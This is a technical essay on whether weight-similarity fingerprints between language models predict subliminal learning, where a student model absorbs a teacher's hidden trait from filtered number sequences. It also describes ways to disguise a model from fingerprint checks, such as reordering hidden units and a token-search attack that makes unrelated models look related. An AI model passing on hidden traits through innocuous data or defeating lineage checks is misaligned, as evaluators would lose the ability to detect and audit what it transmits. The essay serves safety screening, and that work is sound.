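# Whether Fading Weight Similarity Predicts the Loss of Hidden Trait Transfer Between Language Models

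## Hidden trait transfer and evidence of shared ancestry

Hidden trait transfer, which most papers call subliminal learning, happens when a language model picks up another model's trait from training data unrelated to the trait. Researchers call the model that supplies the training signal the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. In the best-known example, a teacher that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists names the owl as its favourite animal far more often than it did before. The effect is usually strongest when both models come from the same pretrained model.

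Suppose a developer wants to train a model on text generated by someone else's model. The developer has both models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds), compares them, and gets a low similarity score. Does the low score mean that hidden traits will not transfer?

If fading weight similarity predicted the loss of hidden trait transfer, evaluators could compare two files of weights instead of testing for transfer directly. A direct test requires training several students and several controls, and it covers only the traits that somebody thought to test for. Comparing weights would also fit the original study's advice, quoted in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, that safety evaluators look at "the origins of models and training data" as well as at behaviour. But further training and other alterations weaken the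 evidence of common descent that weights carry, and the comparison can replace a direct test only if hidden transfer weakens along with that evidence.

### The number-sequence experiment

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) introduced the experiment that most later studies have adapted. The paper appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

Experiments on hidden trait transfer start with a single model. Researchers turn one copy into a teacher by giving it a trait, such as a preference for owls, through a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each request) or fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset). They then ask the teacher for something unrelated to the trait, usually the continuation of a number sequence, but sometimes code or worked mathematics. A filter removes explicit references to the trait, and for number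 sequences it enforces a strict format that allows only numbers and punctuation. The researchers train the original model, which lacks the trait, on the remaining completions to produce the student. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings and count how often it names the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used open models for a version of this experiment, with 10,000 valid completions per dataset and 50 test questions, each answered 100 times.

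Any fine-tuning can shift a model's stated preferences, so the student's answers alone are little evidence of transfer. Cloud and colleagues therefore trained a control student on numbers that the same initial model generated without a system prompt. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that trait probabilities change even when a model is trained on trait-free data, by an amount that depends strongly on how probable the trait was to begin with. The quantity of interest is control-adjusted transfer, the student's rate or probability of showing the trait minus that of the matched control.

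The main result comes from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with the same model as teacher and student. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite, a control-adjusted transfer of more than 48 percentage points.

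Small open models tend to show much less transfer. Yanagisawa and colleagues trained five of them, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on number sequences. The probability of the target animal rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points with biased sequences and 0.03 points with neutral ones. These figures are averages over the whole course of training, so they are not strictly comparable with the 60%, but the gap is too wide for the averaging to explain much of it.

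Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspects that meaningful references to the trait got through the experiment's filter. Cloud answers there that even the model that generated the numbers cannot identify, better than chance, which ones go with a trait. A second piece of evidence seems to me free of that dispute. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not to one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another developer.

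A leaked reference to owls should affect any student model that can read it. A pattern that affects only closely related models must depend on something those models share, which is why hidden transfer is linked to ancestry. That link is weaker than it first appeared, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between models that began from different random weights.

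### How models come to share weights

Initialization sets a model's weights to random values before training begins. Pretraining then adjusts the weights over a very large body of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues released the PolyPythias, a set of small research models with 154 checkpoints per run, from the random weights at step 0 to the finished model at step 143,000 (*PolyPythias*, 2025). A base model is a pretrained model from which somebody makes a teacher or a student.

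Developers can modify a base model in several ways. Fine-tuning adjusts its behaviour with comparatively little data. Continued pretraining resumes training on general or specialist text at a much larger scale. The boundary between the two is loose. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, count Llemma as a fine-tune of Llama 2, although Llemma's developers trained it on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. Pruning makes a model smaller by removing individual weights or whole structures, such as layers.

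These operations often follow one another, forming a chain called a lineage. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes one that begins with Llama-2-7B. Structured pruning makes the model smaller, further pretraining turns it into Sheared-Llama, and fine-tuning on instruction data produces another model. Distance along a lineage can be measured in training steps, tokens, the share of weights removed or the size of the weight change, but these measures do not convert into one another.

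Much fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes each pretrained matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α scales the update. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models, according to Nief and colleagues.

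Unlike all of these, distillation passes on no weights. It trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In hard-label distillation, the student trains on text sampled from the teacher, so it sees only the tokens the teacher happened to choose. In soft-label distillation, it trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) explained in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* why the probabilities carry more information. An image classifier that recognises a BMW still gives "garbage truck" a far higher probability than "carrot", and these small probabilities show how the classifier generalises.

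Tang and colleagues use a form of soft-label distillation in which the student even writes the training text itself. The teacher only scores it. At each position the student reduces the divergence

D(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σ p_S(v) log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly.

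A distilled student can therefore behave like its teacher without descending from it. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that distillation raised agreement between student and teacher by 1.4 percentage points, while their lineage score stayed at about 0.002, compared with nearly 1 for true descendants. A weight-similarity score, which is computed from two models' weights as evidence of common lineage, does not show whether one model has learned from the other.

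### Three meanings of "same base"

Cloud and colleagues describe the condition for transfer as the "same base model" in their experiments and the "same initialization" in their theorem about small training steps. They write "same checkpoint" when they explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 pass traits to each other. In one sentence, Yanagisawa and colleagues treat a shared base model and a shared initialization as the same condition. These distinctions matter for a similarity score, though not in the standard experiment, where every version of the condition holds.

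Two models can have identical random starting weights and no pretraining in common. Some of the PolyPythias, for example, start with the same weights but are trained on their text in different orders. Tang and colleagues found that the models released as having different initializations actually had the same one, and had to retrain two of them.

A common pretrained ancestor is a stronger condition. Llama 2 and Llemma satisfy it because Llemma started from Llama 2's pretrained weights and was then trained on another 750 billion tokens. Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.2-3B also satisfy it, even though their weight matrices have different shapes, because their developers initialized the smaller model by pruning the larger one.

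Near-identical current weights are distinct from shared ancestry. When a system prompt supplies the teacher's trait, the teacher's weights are identical to the student's starting weights, and a lightly fine-tuned teacher's weights differ from them only slightly.

Models with near-identical weights almost certainly have a common pretrained ancestor, and models with a common pretrained ancestor started from the same random initialization. The reverse does not hold in either case. Similarity scores are computed from current weights, but people use them to infer ancestry. Zhu and colleagues define independence by initialization alone, so two models with independent initializations count as independent even if one learned from the other's outputs. A low similarity score may mean that two models never had a common ancestor, or that they had one and their weights have since diverged. If hidden trait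 transfer depends on ancestry, these two cases carry different risks.

### Three senses of fading together

The claim that similarity and transfer fade together could mean that ranking pairs of models by similarity score gives the same order as ranking them by control-adjusted transfer. This would help a developer choose between two possible teachers, but it would not show that either is safe. For example, if three pairs had similarity scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and transfer of 40, 20 and 10 percentage points, the two rankings would match perfectly, but the least similar pair would still show substantial transfer.

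The developer with the low score needs the same cut-off, a score below which transfer disappears. For the cut-off to work, the score must fall to the level of unrelated models at about the same training distance at which students become indistinguishable from their controls. If transfer stops first, the developer rejects harmless data. The error is more serious if the score reaches that level first, because the developer then accepts data that still carries the trait.

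Finding the point where transfer stops is hard because some pairs show no transfer even at zero distance. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as both teacher and student, Yanagisawa and colleagues measured an average change of −0.2 percentage points on number sequences, with a margin of error of 1.1. A null result between two distant relatives of that model therefore could not be attributed to their distance.

Finally, similarity and transfer might have a common cause. Training that moves two models apart could both lower the similarity score and break whatever the student needs to pick up the trait. Agreement between the two in order or cut-off would then be more likely to hold for untested pairs. But other changes can affect the score alone. Zhu and colleagues point out that reordering the hidden units inside a network's layers, with matching changes to the weights on either side, leaves every output the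 same. If a teacher's units are reordered this way, a position-by-position comparison of weights may find almost no resemblance to the student. The teacher's number sequences have not changed, so the student learns from them exactly what it would have learned before.

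## How weight similarity between two models is calculated

The simplest way to compare two models is to line up their weight matrices and compare them entry by entry. Let A be a matrix from the reference model and B the matching matrix from the other model. The size of a matrix, called its Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖A‖ = √(Σ aᵢⱼ²)

Cosine similarity multiplies matching entries, adds the products and divides by both sizes:

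cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

It equals 1 when B is A multiplied by a positive number, and 0 when the products cancel out, in which case the matrices are at right angles. Relative Frobenius distance is the size of the difference divided by the size of the reference matrix:

d(A, B) = ‖B − A‖ / ‖A‖

It is 0 for identical matrices and has no upper limit.

Suppose training turns A into B = A + D, where the change D is at right angles to A and r times its size. The relative distance is then r. In the cosine, the products of A with D cancel, which leaves ‖A‖² on top, and by Pythagoras ‖B‖ = ‖A‖√(1 + r²). So

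cos(A, B) = 1/√(1 + r²)

When the change is a tenth the size of the original weights (r = 0.1), the cosine is 0.995. It falls to 0.707 at r = 1 and 0.316 at r = 3. These figures assume that the change is perpendicular to the original weights. This is reasonable because, among millions of weights, a change unrelated to the original values is almost always close to perpendicular. The assumption fails if training also shrinks the original weights. If they halve while the model gains a perpendicular change with r = 1, the cosine is 0.447 instead of 0.707.

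Two independent random initializations of equal size have a cosine near 0, because positive and negative products nearly cancel. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the cosine is typically within about 0.0002 of zero. The squared relative distance is then about 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the distance is about √2, or 1.41.

A descendant whose weights have undergone a perpendicular change of r = 1.41 has the same relative distance as an unrelated model, but its cosine is 0.577. Cosine is therefore better evidence of descent, but distance is better for measuring small changes because a change of r = 0.01 lowers the cosine by only 0.00005.

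In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) joined all of a language model's weights into one vector and calculated the cosine between it and the base model's vector. They called the result parameter cosine similarity, or PCS. Models fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, had a high PCS with it, while independently pretrained models had a PCS of almost zero.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to lower the score by fine-tuning LLaMA with an extra penalty on its cosine similarity with the base model. The model's performance deteriorated quickly as the cosine similarity fell.

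PCS can only compare matrices that have the same shape and keep their entries in the same order. If a developer narrows a layer or adds tokens to the vocabulary, some entries have no counterpart. In its PCS comparison, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* also omits models compressed with GPTQ, which stores weights at low precision, because PCS cannot compare them.

### Reordering and rescaling

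After training, PCS is hard to lower without damaging the model, but Zhu and colleagues point out that reordering the hidden units lowers it without harming the model. The reason lies in the matrix arithmetic of the feed-forward layers. These language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers and feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer multiplies its input X by a matrix W₁, applies a function σ to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂. Leaving out constants, its output is σ(XW₁)W₂.

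Each column of W₁ and the matching row of W₂ belong to one hidden unit. A permutation matrix P reorders the columns, and its transpose Pᵀ puts them back, so PPᵀ is the identity matrix I. Because σ treats every number separately, reordering before or after it makes no difference:

σ(XW₁P)PᵀW₂ = σ(XW₁)PPᵀW₂ = σ(XW₁)W₂

For example, if W₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), swapping the two hidden units gives rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The cosine between the two versions is 0 and the relative distance is √2, the values expected of unrelated random matrices.

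Attention layers allow even more freedom. Their query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how much each token draws on the others, and their value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it takes from them. The query and key matrices affect the result only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. Someone can therefore multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix C and W_K by the transpose of C's inverse, and the two cancel:

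(W_QC)(C⁻¹W_Kᵀ) = W_QW_Kᵀ

In the simplest case, C multiplies every query weight by 10, and the key weights shrink to a tenth of their original values. The relative distance between the old and new query matrices is then 9, but the output doesn't change.

In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) applied the reordering to OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights. The absolute changes in the query weights added up to about 2.7 million, but the raw scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities changed by less than 0.0001, which is rounding error.

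Ordinary fine-tuning does not shuffle units, so a raw comparison of weights avoids this problem when the developer has documented every step. The comparison can mislead if somebody has shuffled the units to disguise a model, perhaps to hide a breach of licence.

### Invariant products in HuRef

HuRef compares products of weights in which the disguising matrices cancel. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes these products as coming mainly from the attention and feed-forward layers. They also use the embedding matrix X, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

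Someone who disguises a whole model can reorder the embedding columns with a permutation P, reorder the feed-forward units with another permutation R, and mix the attention weights with invertible matrices C₁ and C₂. To keep the model's output the same, the changes have to fit together:

- X becomes XP
- W_Q becomes PᵀW_QC₁, and W_Kᵀ becomes C₁⁻¹W_KᵀP
- W_V becomes PᵀW_VC₂, and W_O becomes C₂⁻¹W_OP
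- W₁ becomes PᵀW₁R, and W₂ becomes RᵀW₂P

HuRef's three invariant terms multiply these matrices in an order that places each disguising matrix next to its inverse:

M_a = XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ

M_b = XW_VW_OXᵀ

M_f = XW₁W₂Xᵀ

Putting the disguised weights into M_a gives

(XP)(PᵀW_QC₁)(C₁⁻¹W_KᵀP)(PᵀXᵀ) = XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ

since PPᵀ = I and C₁C₁⁻¹ = I. The same substitution leaves M_b and M_f unchanged, with C₂ and R cancelling in the middle. The cosine similarity between two models' invariant terms is the invariant cosine similarity, or ICS.

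Each term is a square table with one row and one column per token. An entry in M_a gives how strongly one token would attend to another if their embeddings went straight into that layer. M_f leaves out the function σ between W₁ and W₂, so its entries can't be interpreted this way, and it serves only for comparison.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* computes ICS with 4,096 rarely used tokens and the last two layers, because the full vocabulary would make the tables enormous. This gives six tables with about 100 million numbers in total. Rare tokens work well because further training seldom changes their embeddings.

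The size of each table depends on the number of tokens, not the width of the layers, so ICS can compare a model with a narrower descendant. ICS needs the same tokens in both vocabularies, so a developer who replaces the vocabulary and trains new embeddings removes the common reference points, even if the other layers are unchanged.

Whoever chooses the tokens can also manipulate the score. Zhang and colleagues searched for a token sequence that would make two unrelated models, Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, look similar. After 100 rounds of random substitutions and selection, the similarity between their HuRef feature vectors rose from 28% to 95%. HuRef compresses the invariant terms into these vectors, then turns the vectors into pictures of dogs so that companies can publish a fingerprint without revealing their weights. The attack altered neither model, so an ICS score means little unless someone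 other than the claimant picks the tokens.

### Singular values and eigenvalues in SELF

SELF, which appeared in December 2025, avoids the token problem by using attention weights alone. It starts from two products of the query and key matrices:

X_σ = W_QW_Kᵀ and X_λ = W_QᵀW_K

Here X_σ is a square matrix with one row and one column for each of the model's internal dimensions, and X_λ is the same size as the attention projection. The reordering P and mixing C described above turn X_σ into PX_σPᵀ, for a suitably oriented P. This rearranges the entries of X_σ but leaves its singular values unchanged, because singular values measure how much a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and reordering the axes does not change the amount of stretching.

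X_λ becomes CᵀX_λ(Cᵀ)⁻¹. The permutation cancels, and the mixing remains only as a change of coordinates. This leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, because an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it preserves, and that factor does not depend on the coordinates.

Zhang and colleagues build the fingerprint from the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues of each of the first eight layers. They scale each list to length 1, so that only the relative sizes of its values matter, and stack the 16 lists into a table of 4,096 numbers. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between two models' tables. More closely related models have lower scores, whereas with cosine similarity they would have higher ones.

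Small changes to the weights should produce small changes in the fingerprint. For singular values there is a firm guarantee, known as Weyl's inequality:

|σᵢ(M + ΔM) − σᵢ(M)| ≤ ‖ΔM‖₂

When a matrix changes by ΔM, no singular value can move further than the most ΔM can stretch a unit vector. The bound for eigenvalues is weaker because it multiplies this quantity by a sensitivity factor. In the first eight layers of Llama2-7B, the factor averaged between about 21 and 35, and it reached 931 for one eigenvalue. The evidence that the eigenvalue half of the fingerprint is stable therefore comes more from measurement than from theory. The eigenvalues of Llama2-7B's chat and coding versions moved far less than the bound allows.

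SELF can compare models with different layer widths because it always keeps 256 values, and changing the vocabulary has no effect because SELF never uses the embeddings. In some newer models, several query heads share one set of key weights, so their query and key matrices have different shapes. Zhang and colleagues repeat the shared weights until the shapes match.

Removed layers are harder for SELF to handle. It pairs layers by position, so deleting an early layer would shift every later pair. GhostSpec, which also uses the singular values of attention products, aligns the layers before comparing them. SELF can also miss a merged model if the base model contributed too little to it. Its main failures on one benchmark involved dot-v2.7, which contains a small proportion of TinyLlama's weights.

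### Family trees from pairwise distances

A similarity score for one pair of models cannot show which came first, or whether one descends from the other or both descend from a third. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) presents a method called MoTHer that aims to recover whole family trees from weights. It takes a collection of models with the same architecture and produces a tree with arrows from parents to children.

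For fully fine-tuned models, MoTHer takes the distance between matching layers and averages over all L layers:

ℓ(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖u_l − v_l‖

In a tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models. The geometry of the earlier example helps explain why. If two children each receive a perpendicular change of size s from their parent, and the two changes are also perpendicular to each other, the children are √2·s apart, so each is closer to the parent than to its sibling. For the same reason, a grandchild is √2·s from its grandparent.

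Two models fine-tuned from the same base with LoRA updates of ranks 8 and 16 differ, in each layer, by a matrix of rank at most 24. MoTHer therefore measures the distance between LoRA models as the largest rank of their weight difference in any layer. When Horwitz and colleagues used the ordinary distance instead for LoRA models of varying rank, accuracy fell from 100% to 78%.

Distance is the same in both directions, so the arrows need other evidence. MoTHer uses kurtosis, which is high when a set of weights contains many extreme values:

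k(u) = Σ E[(u_l − μ)⁴] / (E[(u_l − μ)²])²

Here E is the average over a layer's weights, μ is their mean, and the sum runs over layers. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises almost steadily during general pretraining and falls during specialised fine-tuning. If one fine-tuned model was trained directly from another, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. The rule reverses for general pretraining, so the user has to know which kind of training took place.

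The algorithm adds a penalty to the distance wherever an arrow would contradict the direction indicated by the kurtosis, then finds the tree with the lowest total. The penalty is 0.3 times the average distance, a value that Horwitz and colleagues chose arbitrarily after finding that other values barely changed the results.

Most tests of MoTHer used image classifiers. In a collection of 105 fully fine-tuned models from five unrelated ancestors, it correctly identified 94% of the parent-child links, including their direction. For five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it recovered all but one link. These results are encouraging, but language models further trained on hundreds of billions of tokens are a harder case. The method also assumes that every model has a single parent, which rules out merged models.

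### Where to draw the line between related and unrelated

None of these formulas includes a cut-off for calling two models related. Researchers choose one by scoring pairs of models whose history they know and looking for a value that separates the related pairs from the unrelated ones.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* follows earlier work in using a cut-off of 0.5 for both PCS and ICS. In its test set, which covers seven model families, unrelated pairs had an average PCS of 0.034 and an average ICS of 0.003. No unrelated pair reached the cut-off under either score, but PCS missed 7 of 84 related pairs and ICS missed 6 of 98. Because unrelated pairs average so close to zero, 0.5 is a cautious choice, and a lower cut-off might well have caught more related pairs.

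SELF uses a distance of 24 as the cut-off between related and unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues first compared Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with their known descendants, which all had distances below 21, and with ten unrelated models, which all had distances above 34. They then tried cut-offs from 22 to 33 on LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, and 24 gave the highest accuracy, 99.6%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because they chose the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same benchmark. A heavily pruned descendant of Llama2-7B also had a distance of 23.25, only just below the cut-off.

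Another approach is to choose a cut-off that gives a fixed rate of false alarms. If 1% of unrelated LeafBench pairs pass as related, SELF detects 97.9% of the related pairs and ICS detects 88.8%.

MoTHer has no general distance cut-off for calling two models related. It groups the models by distance before building the trees, and Horwitz and colleagues supply the number of groups. A developer who doesn't know whether two models are related does not have that number.

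These choices make sense for copyright disputes, where the worst mistake is to accuse an innocent developer. Someone screening training data for hidden traits is more worried about missing a related model, so they should treat a pair that scores between the unrelated pairs and the published cut-off as possibly related.

### Scores designed to detect descent

Researchers designed all of these scores to detect whether one model descends from another, and they favoured weights that change little when a model's behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues chose query and key matrices for SELF partly because they expected them to stay comparatively stable during fine-tuning for new facts or a new style. They also compared groups of layers by the gap between the most distant relative and the closest unrelated model. The gap was 11.3 for the first eight layers and −10.3 for the last eight, where the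 negative value means that some unrelated models looked closer than some relatives.

That selection is sensible for a lineage test, but it makes the score least responsive to the kind of change that might give a teacher its trait or alter what a student can learn from it. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) rather than weights, but it too tests whether one model descends from another.

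Three models that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model each had a SELF distance of 5 or less from the Qwen or Llama model that supplied its starting weights. This correctly identifies which models they descend from, but it doesn't show what they learned from R1.

HuRef and SELF include some tests of behaviour, which check whether a model still works after someone has tried to disguise it. But none of PCS, ICS, SELF or MoTHer was fitted to predict how a model behaves or what a student would learn from its outputs.

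## How further training and pruning lower similarity scores

Most published measurements start from Llama-2-7B, which was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. Several teams have scored the same six models derived from it. Code Llama specialises in programming, WizardMath and Llemma in mathematics, Llama-2-finance in finance and Chinese-Llama-2 in Chinese, while Vicuna is a chatbot. Their further training ranges from 5 million to about 700 billion tokens (Zhu and colleagues put Llemma's figure at 750 billion).

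### Fine-tuning and continued pretraining

In the 2024 REEF paper, Zhang and colleagues found that ICS was 0.9994 for WizardMath after 1.8 billion further tokens, 0.4996 for Chinese-Llama-2 after 13 billion, and 0.2550 for Code Llama after 500 billion. It was 0.2257 for Llemma. PCS appeared to fail after much less training. It was 0.9985 for Vicuna after 370 million tokens, but 0.0250 for WizardMath, no higher than for unrelated models.

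*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, which introduced a fingerprint called TrFP, scored the same models and got different results. PCS was 0.9996 for WizardMath, 0.9276 for Chinese-Llama-2, 0.5333 for Code Llama and 0.5081 for Llemma. ICS, however, fell further than in the earlier study, to 0.4626 for Chinese-Llama-2, 0.0175 for Code Llama and 0.0159 for Llemma.

The early collapse of PCS is probably caused by misaligned weight vectors. The REEF team flattened each model's weights into vectors. If a derivative has even one extra token in its vocabulary, its embedding matrix gains a row, which shifts every later weight in a single long vector, so the cosine compares unrelated entries. WizardMath's ICS of 0.9994 also makes it unlikely that training on 1.8 billion tokens erased all resemblance. A third set of measurements, in *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), supports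 the higher figures, with a PCS of 0.9965 for WizardMath and 0.5301 for Code Llama. The SELF paper also reports the low values, but they are copied from REEF.

The three teams also report different ICS values, and none is obviously right. Code Llama's ICS is 0.2550 in the REEF paper, 0.0175 in the TrFP paper and 0.5112 in the AttnDiff paper. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, Code Llama counts as a descendant of Llama-2-7B only in the AttnDiff paper. ICS depends on which tokens the researcher chooses, which may explain some of the difference.

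The newer PCS values give a rough idea of how far the weights moved. If the change is perpendicular to the original weights, a PCS of 0.9996 means the change is about 0.03 times the size of those weights. The same calculation gives a ratio of 0.40 for Chinese-Llama-2 and 1.59 for Code Llama.

ICS can fall faster than PCS because it compares products of four matrices. If each matrix has a cosine similarity of c with its original, and the changes are unrelated, the product has a cosine similarity of roughly c⁴, which is 0.08 for c = 0.53. ICS also covers only the last two layers here, so it does not reflect the average over the model.

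The number of tokens is a poor guide to how much further training changes a model's weights. WizardMath was further trained on 360 times as many tokens as Llama-2-finance, yet its PCS is higher (0.9996 against 0.9980). Its SELF distance is also lower (0.46 against 0.85), which again indicates a closer relation to the base model. The learning rate, the data and the choice of which weights to train can matter more than the token count.

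For SELF, Zhang and colleagues measured a distance of 1.21 for Chinese-Llama-2, 12.66 for Code Llama and 12.71 for Llemma. By their measurements, Code Llama's query weights changed 13 to 20 times as much in each of the first eight layers as those of Llama-2-7B-chat, a lightly fine-tuned relative. Code Llama's SELF distance was about 15 times as large as Llama-2-7B-chat's. SELF therefore responds to the size of the weight change, but all three distances are well below the cut-off of 24. Among the fine-tuned related models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B came closest to the cut-off, at 20.98 from Qwen2.5-7B.

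Deliberate training did not push the SELF distance past the cut-off either. The same researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to make its fingerprint as different as possible from the original, and averaged the results over four random seeds. By the ninth step, the model had become much worse at predicting text, but its distance was still below 17.

All these results compare finished models from different developers, so they do not show how similarity changes as a model trains on more tokens. Measuring that would require continuing one model's pretraining on one dataset and scoring checkpoints at fixed token counts. Without those measurements, we cannot tell how many tokens it takes for PCS or ICS to cross 0.5. Chinese-Llama-2's developers, for example, both expanded its vocabulary and trained it on 13 billion tokens, and the published scores do not separate the effects of the two changes.

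### Removing weights and retraining the rest

Developers usually retrain a pruned model to recover its abilities. Researchers can measure the effects of pruning and retraining separately in the Sheared-LLaMA lineage, because it includes a copy of the model after pruning, another after retraining, and a third after it was then fine-tuned on ShareGPT instruction data. The lineage has versions with 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion weights.

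Structured pruning alone lowers PCS to about the level of unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports that, before any retraining, the pruned models had a PCS of 0.023 (1.3 billion weights) and 0.030 (2.7 billion), both slightly below the 0.034 average for unrelated pairs. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or layers, so matching positions no longer hold matching weights, even where the remaining weights still resemble the originals.

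Pruning and retraining both lower ICS. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, ICS was 0.450 after pruning and 0.289 after retraining. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.572 after pruning and 0.407 after retraining. Instruction tuning then lowered it by less than 0.003. Most of the loss came from pruning, but retraining brought the larger model below the 0.5 cut-off.

SELF moves in the opposite direction during retraining. Zhang and colleagues measured a SELF distance of 23.25 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model after pruning and 16.81 after retraining. For the larger model, the distance fell from 11.05 to 9.81. The retrained models were closer to their ancestor by this measure, even though they had been altered more in total. One possible explanation is that retraining partly restores the relative strengths of the attention directions that pruning had disturbed.

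Unstructured pruning lowers every score much less because it sets individual weights to zero and leaves the matrices' shapes alone. The REEF team tested three such models, made with SparseGPT, Wanda and GBLM-Pruner. PCS was between 0.956 and 0.962, and ICS was about 0.95. When pruning only sets weights to zero, the cosine between the original and pruned weights equals the square root of the share of the squared total that remains. If the weights are normally distributed, the half with the smallest magnitudes contains only about 7% of that total, so deleting it gives a cosine of √0.93, or about 0.96, which is close to the measured scores.

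Pruning, unlike continued pretraining, has been tested in increasing amounts. Zhang and colleagues used LLM-Pruner to remove from 10% to 90% of Llama-2-7B's parameters in blocks, or from 3 to 27 of its layers, without retraining. PCS failed in every case. ICS declined as the pruning ratio rose and failed when whole layers were removed. REEF still identified the models at the highest ratios.

However, the most heavily pruned models were barely usable, with very high perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. SELF's developers ran a similar test with SliceGPT, another structured pruning method. At a pruning ratio of 0.25, Llama-2-7B predicted one standard text collection worse than an older type of language model did, but its SELF distance was still below 24. A developer is unlikely to choose such a damaged model as a teacher, so the results at the heaviest pruning levels have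 little bearing on realistic training data.

### Scores computed from activations

REEF, AttnDiff and TrFP run both models on the same text and compare what happens inside them. They need access to the models' internals but do not compare the weights.

REEF gives each model 200 questions and records the activations for the last token of each question at layer 18. These form a matrix X for one model and Y for the other, with one row per question. The method then builds a table K_X = XXᵀ, whose entries show how similar the first model's activations are for each pair of questions, and a matching table K_Y for the second. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two tables:

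CKA(X, Y) = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / √[tr(K_X H K_X H) · tr(K_Y H K_Y H)]

Here tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal, and H subtracts averages. Both tables are 200 × 200 however wide the models are, so CKA can compare a model with a narrower descendant. Reordering the units changes neither table. Fine-tuning can alter many weights without changing the pattern, as long as questions that produced similar activations in the original model still do. REEF scored 0.995 for Code Llama and 0.996 for Llemma in its developers' own test.

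AttnDiff uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". In each attention head, it subtracts the attention pattern for the first prompt from the pattern for the second and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 3,072 numbers per pair of prompts. It then uses CKA to compare the tables of these numbers for two models. The lowest score that Zhang and colleagues report for a pruned descendant of Llama-2-7B is 0.9879. Their table also lists PCS, ICS and REEF scores for these models, but those are identical to the figures in the REEF paper, so they are not independent evidence.

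TrFP follows a model's hidden state, the list of activations that each layer receives and modifies. If h⁽ˡ⁾ is the state after l layers, the next layer changes it by d⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ − h⁽ˡ⁾. TrFP records three numbers for each layer and each of 200 texts:

- the relative size of the change, ‖d⁽ˡ⁾‖ / ‖h⁽ˡ⁾‖
- the difference between that relative size and the previous layer's
- the distance from the starting state, ‖h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾‖

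TrFP subtracts the average over the 200 texts at each layer, puts the three numbers on a common scale, and averages the cosine similarity between the two models' lists. The calculation uses only lengths, so the order of the units has no effect. If one model has fewer layers, it compares layers at the same relative depth.

These methods outlast PCS and ICS largely because they discard so much information that many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same pattern of similarities or lengths. Their scores also depend heavily on what they discard. When AttnDiff was run on ordinary attention patterns without the subtraction, similarity to Llama-2-7B fell from 0.99 to 0.51 for Code Llama and from 0.99 to 0.29 for Llemma. When TrFP was limited to the layer-to-layer difference, the average score for fine-tuned models was 0.57, compared with more than 0.999 when it used all three numbers.

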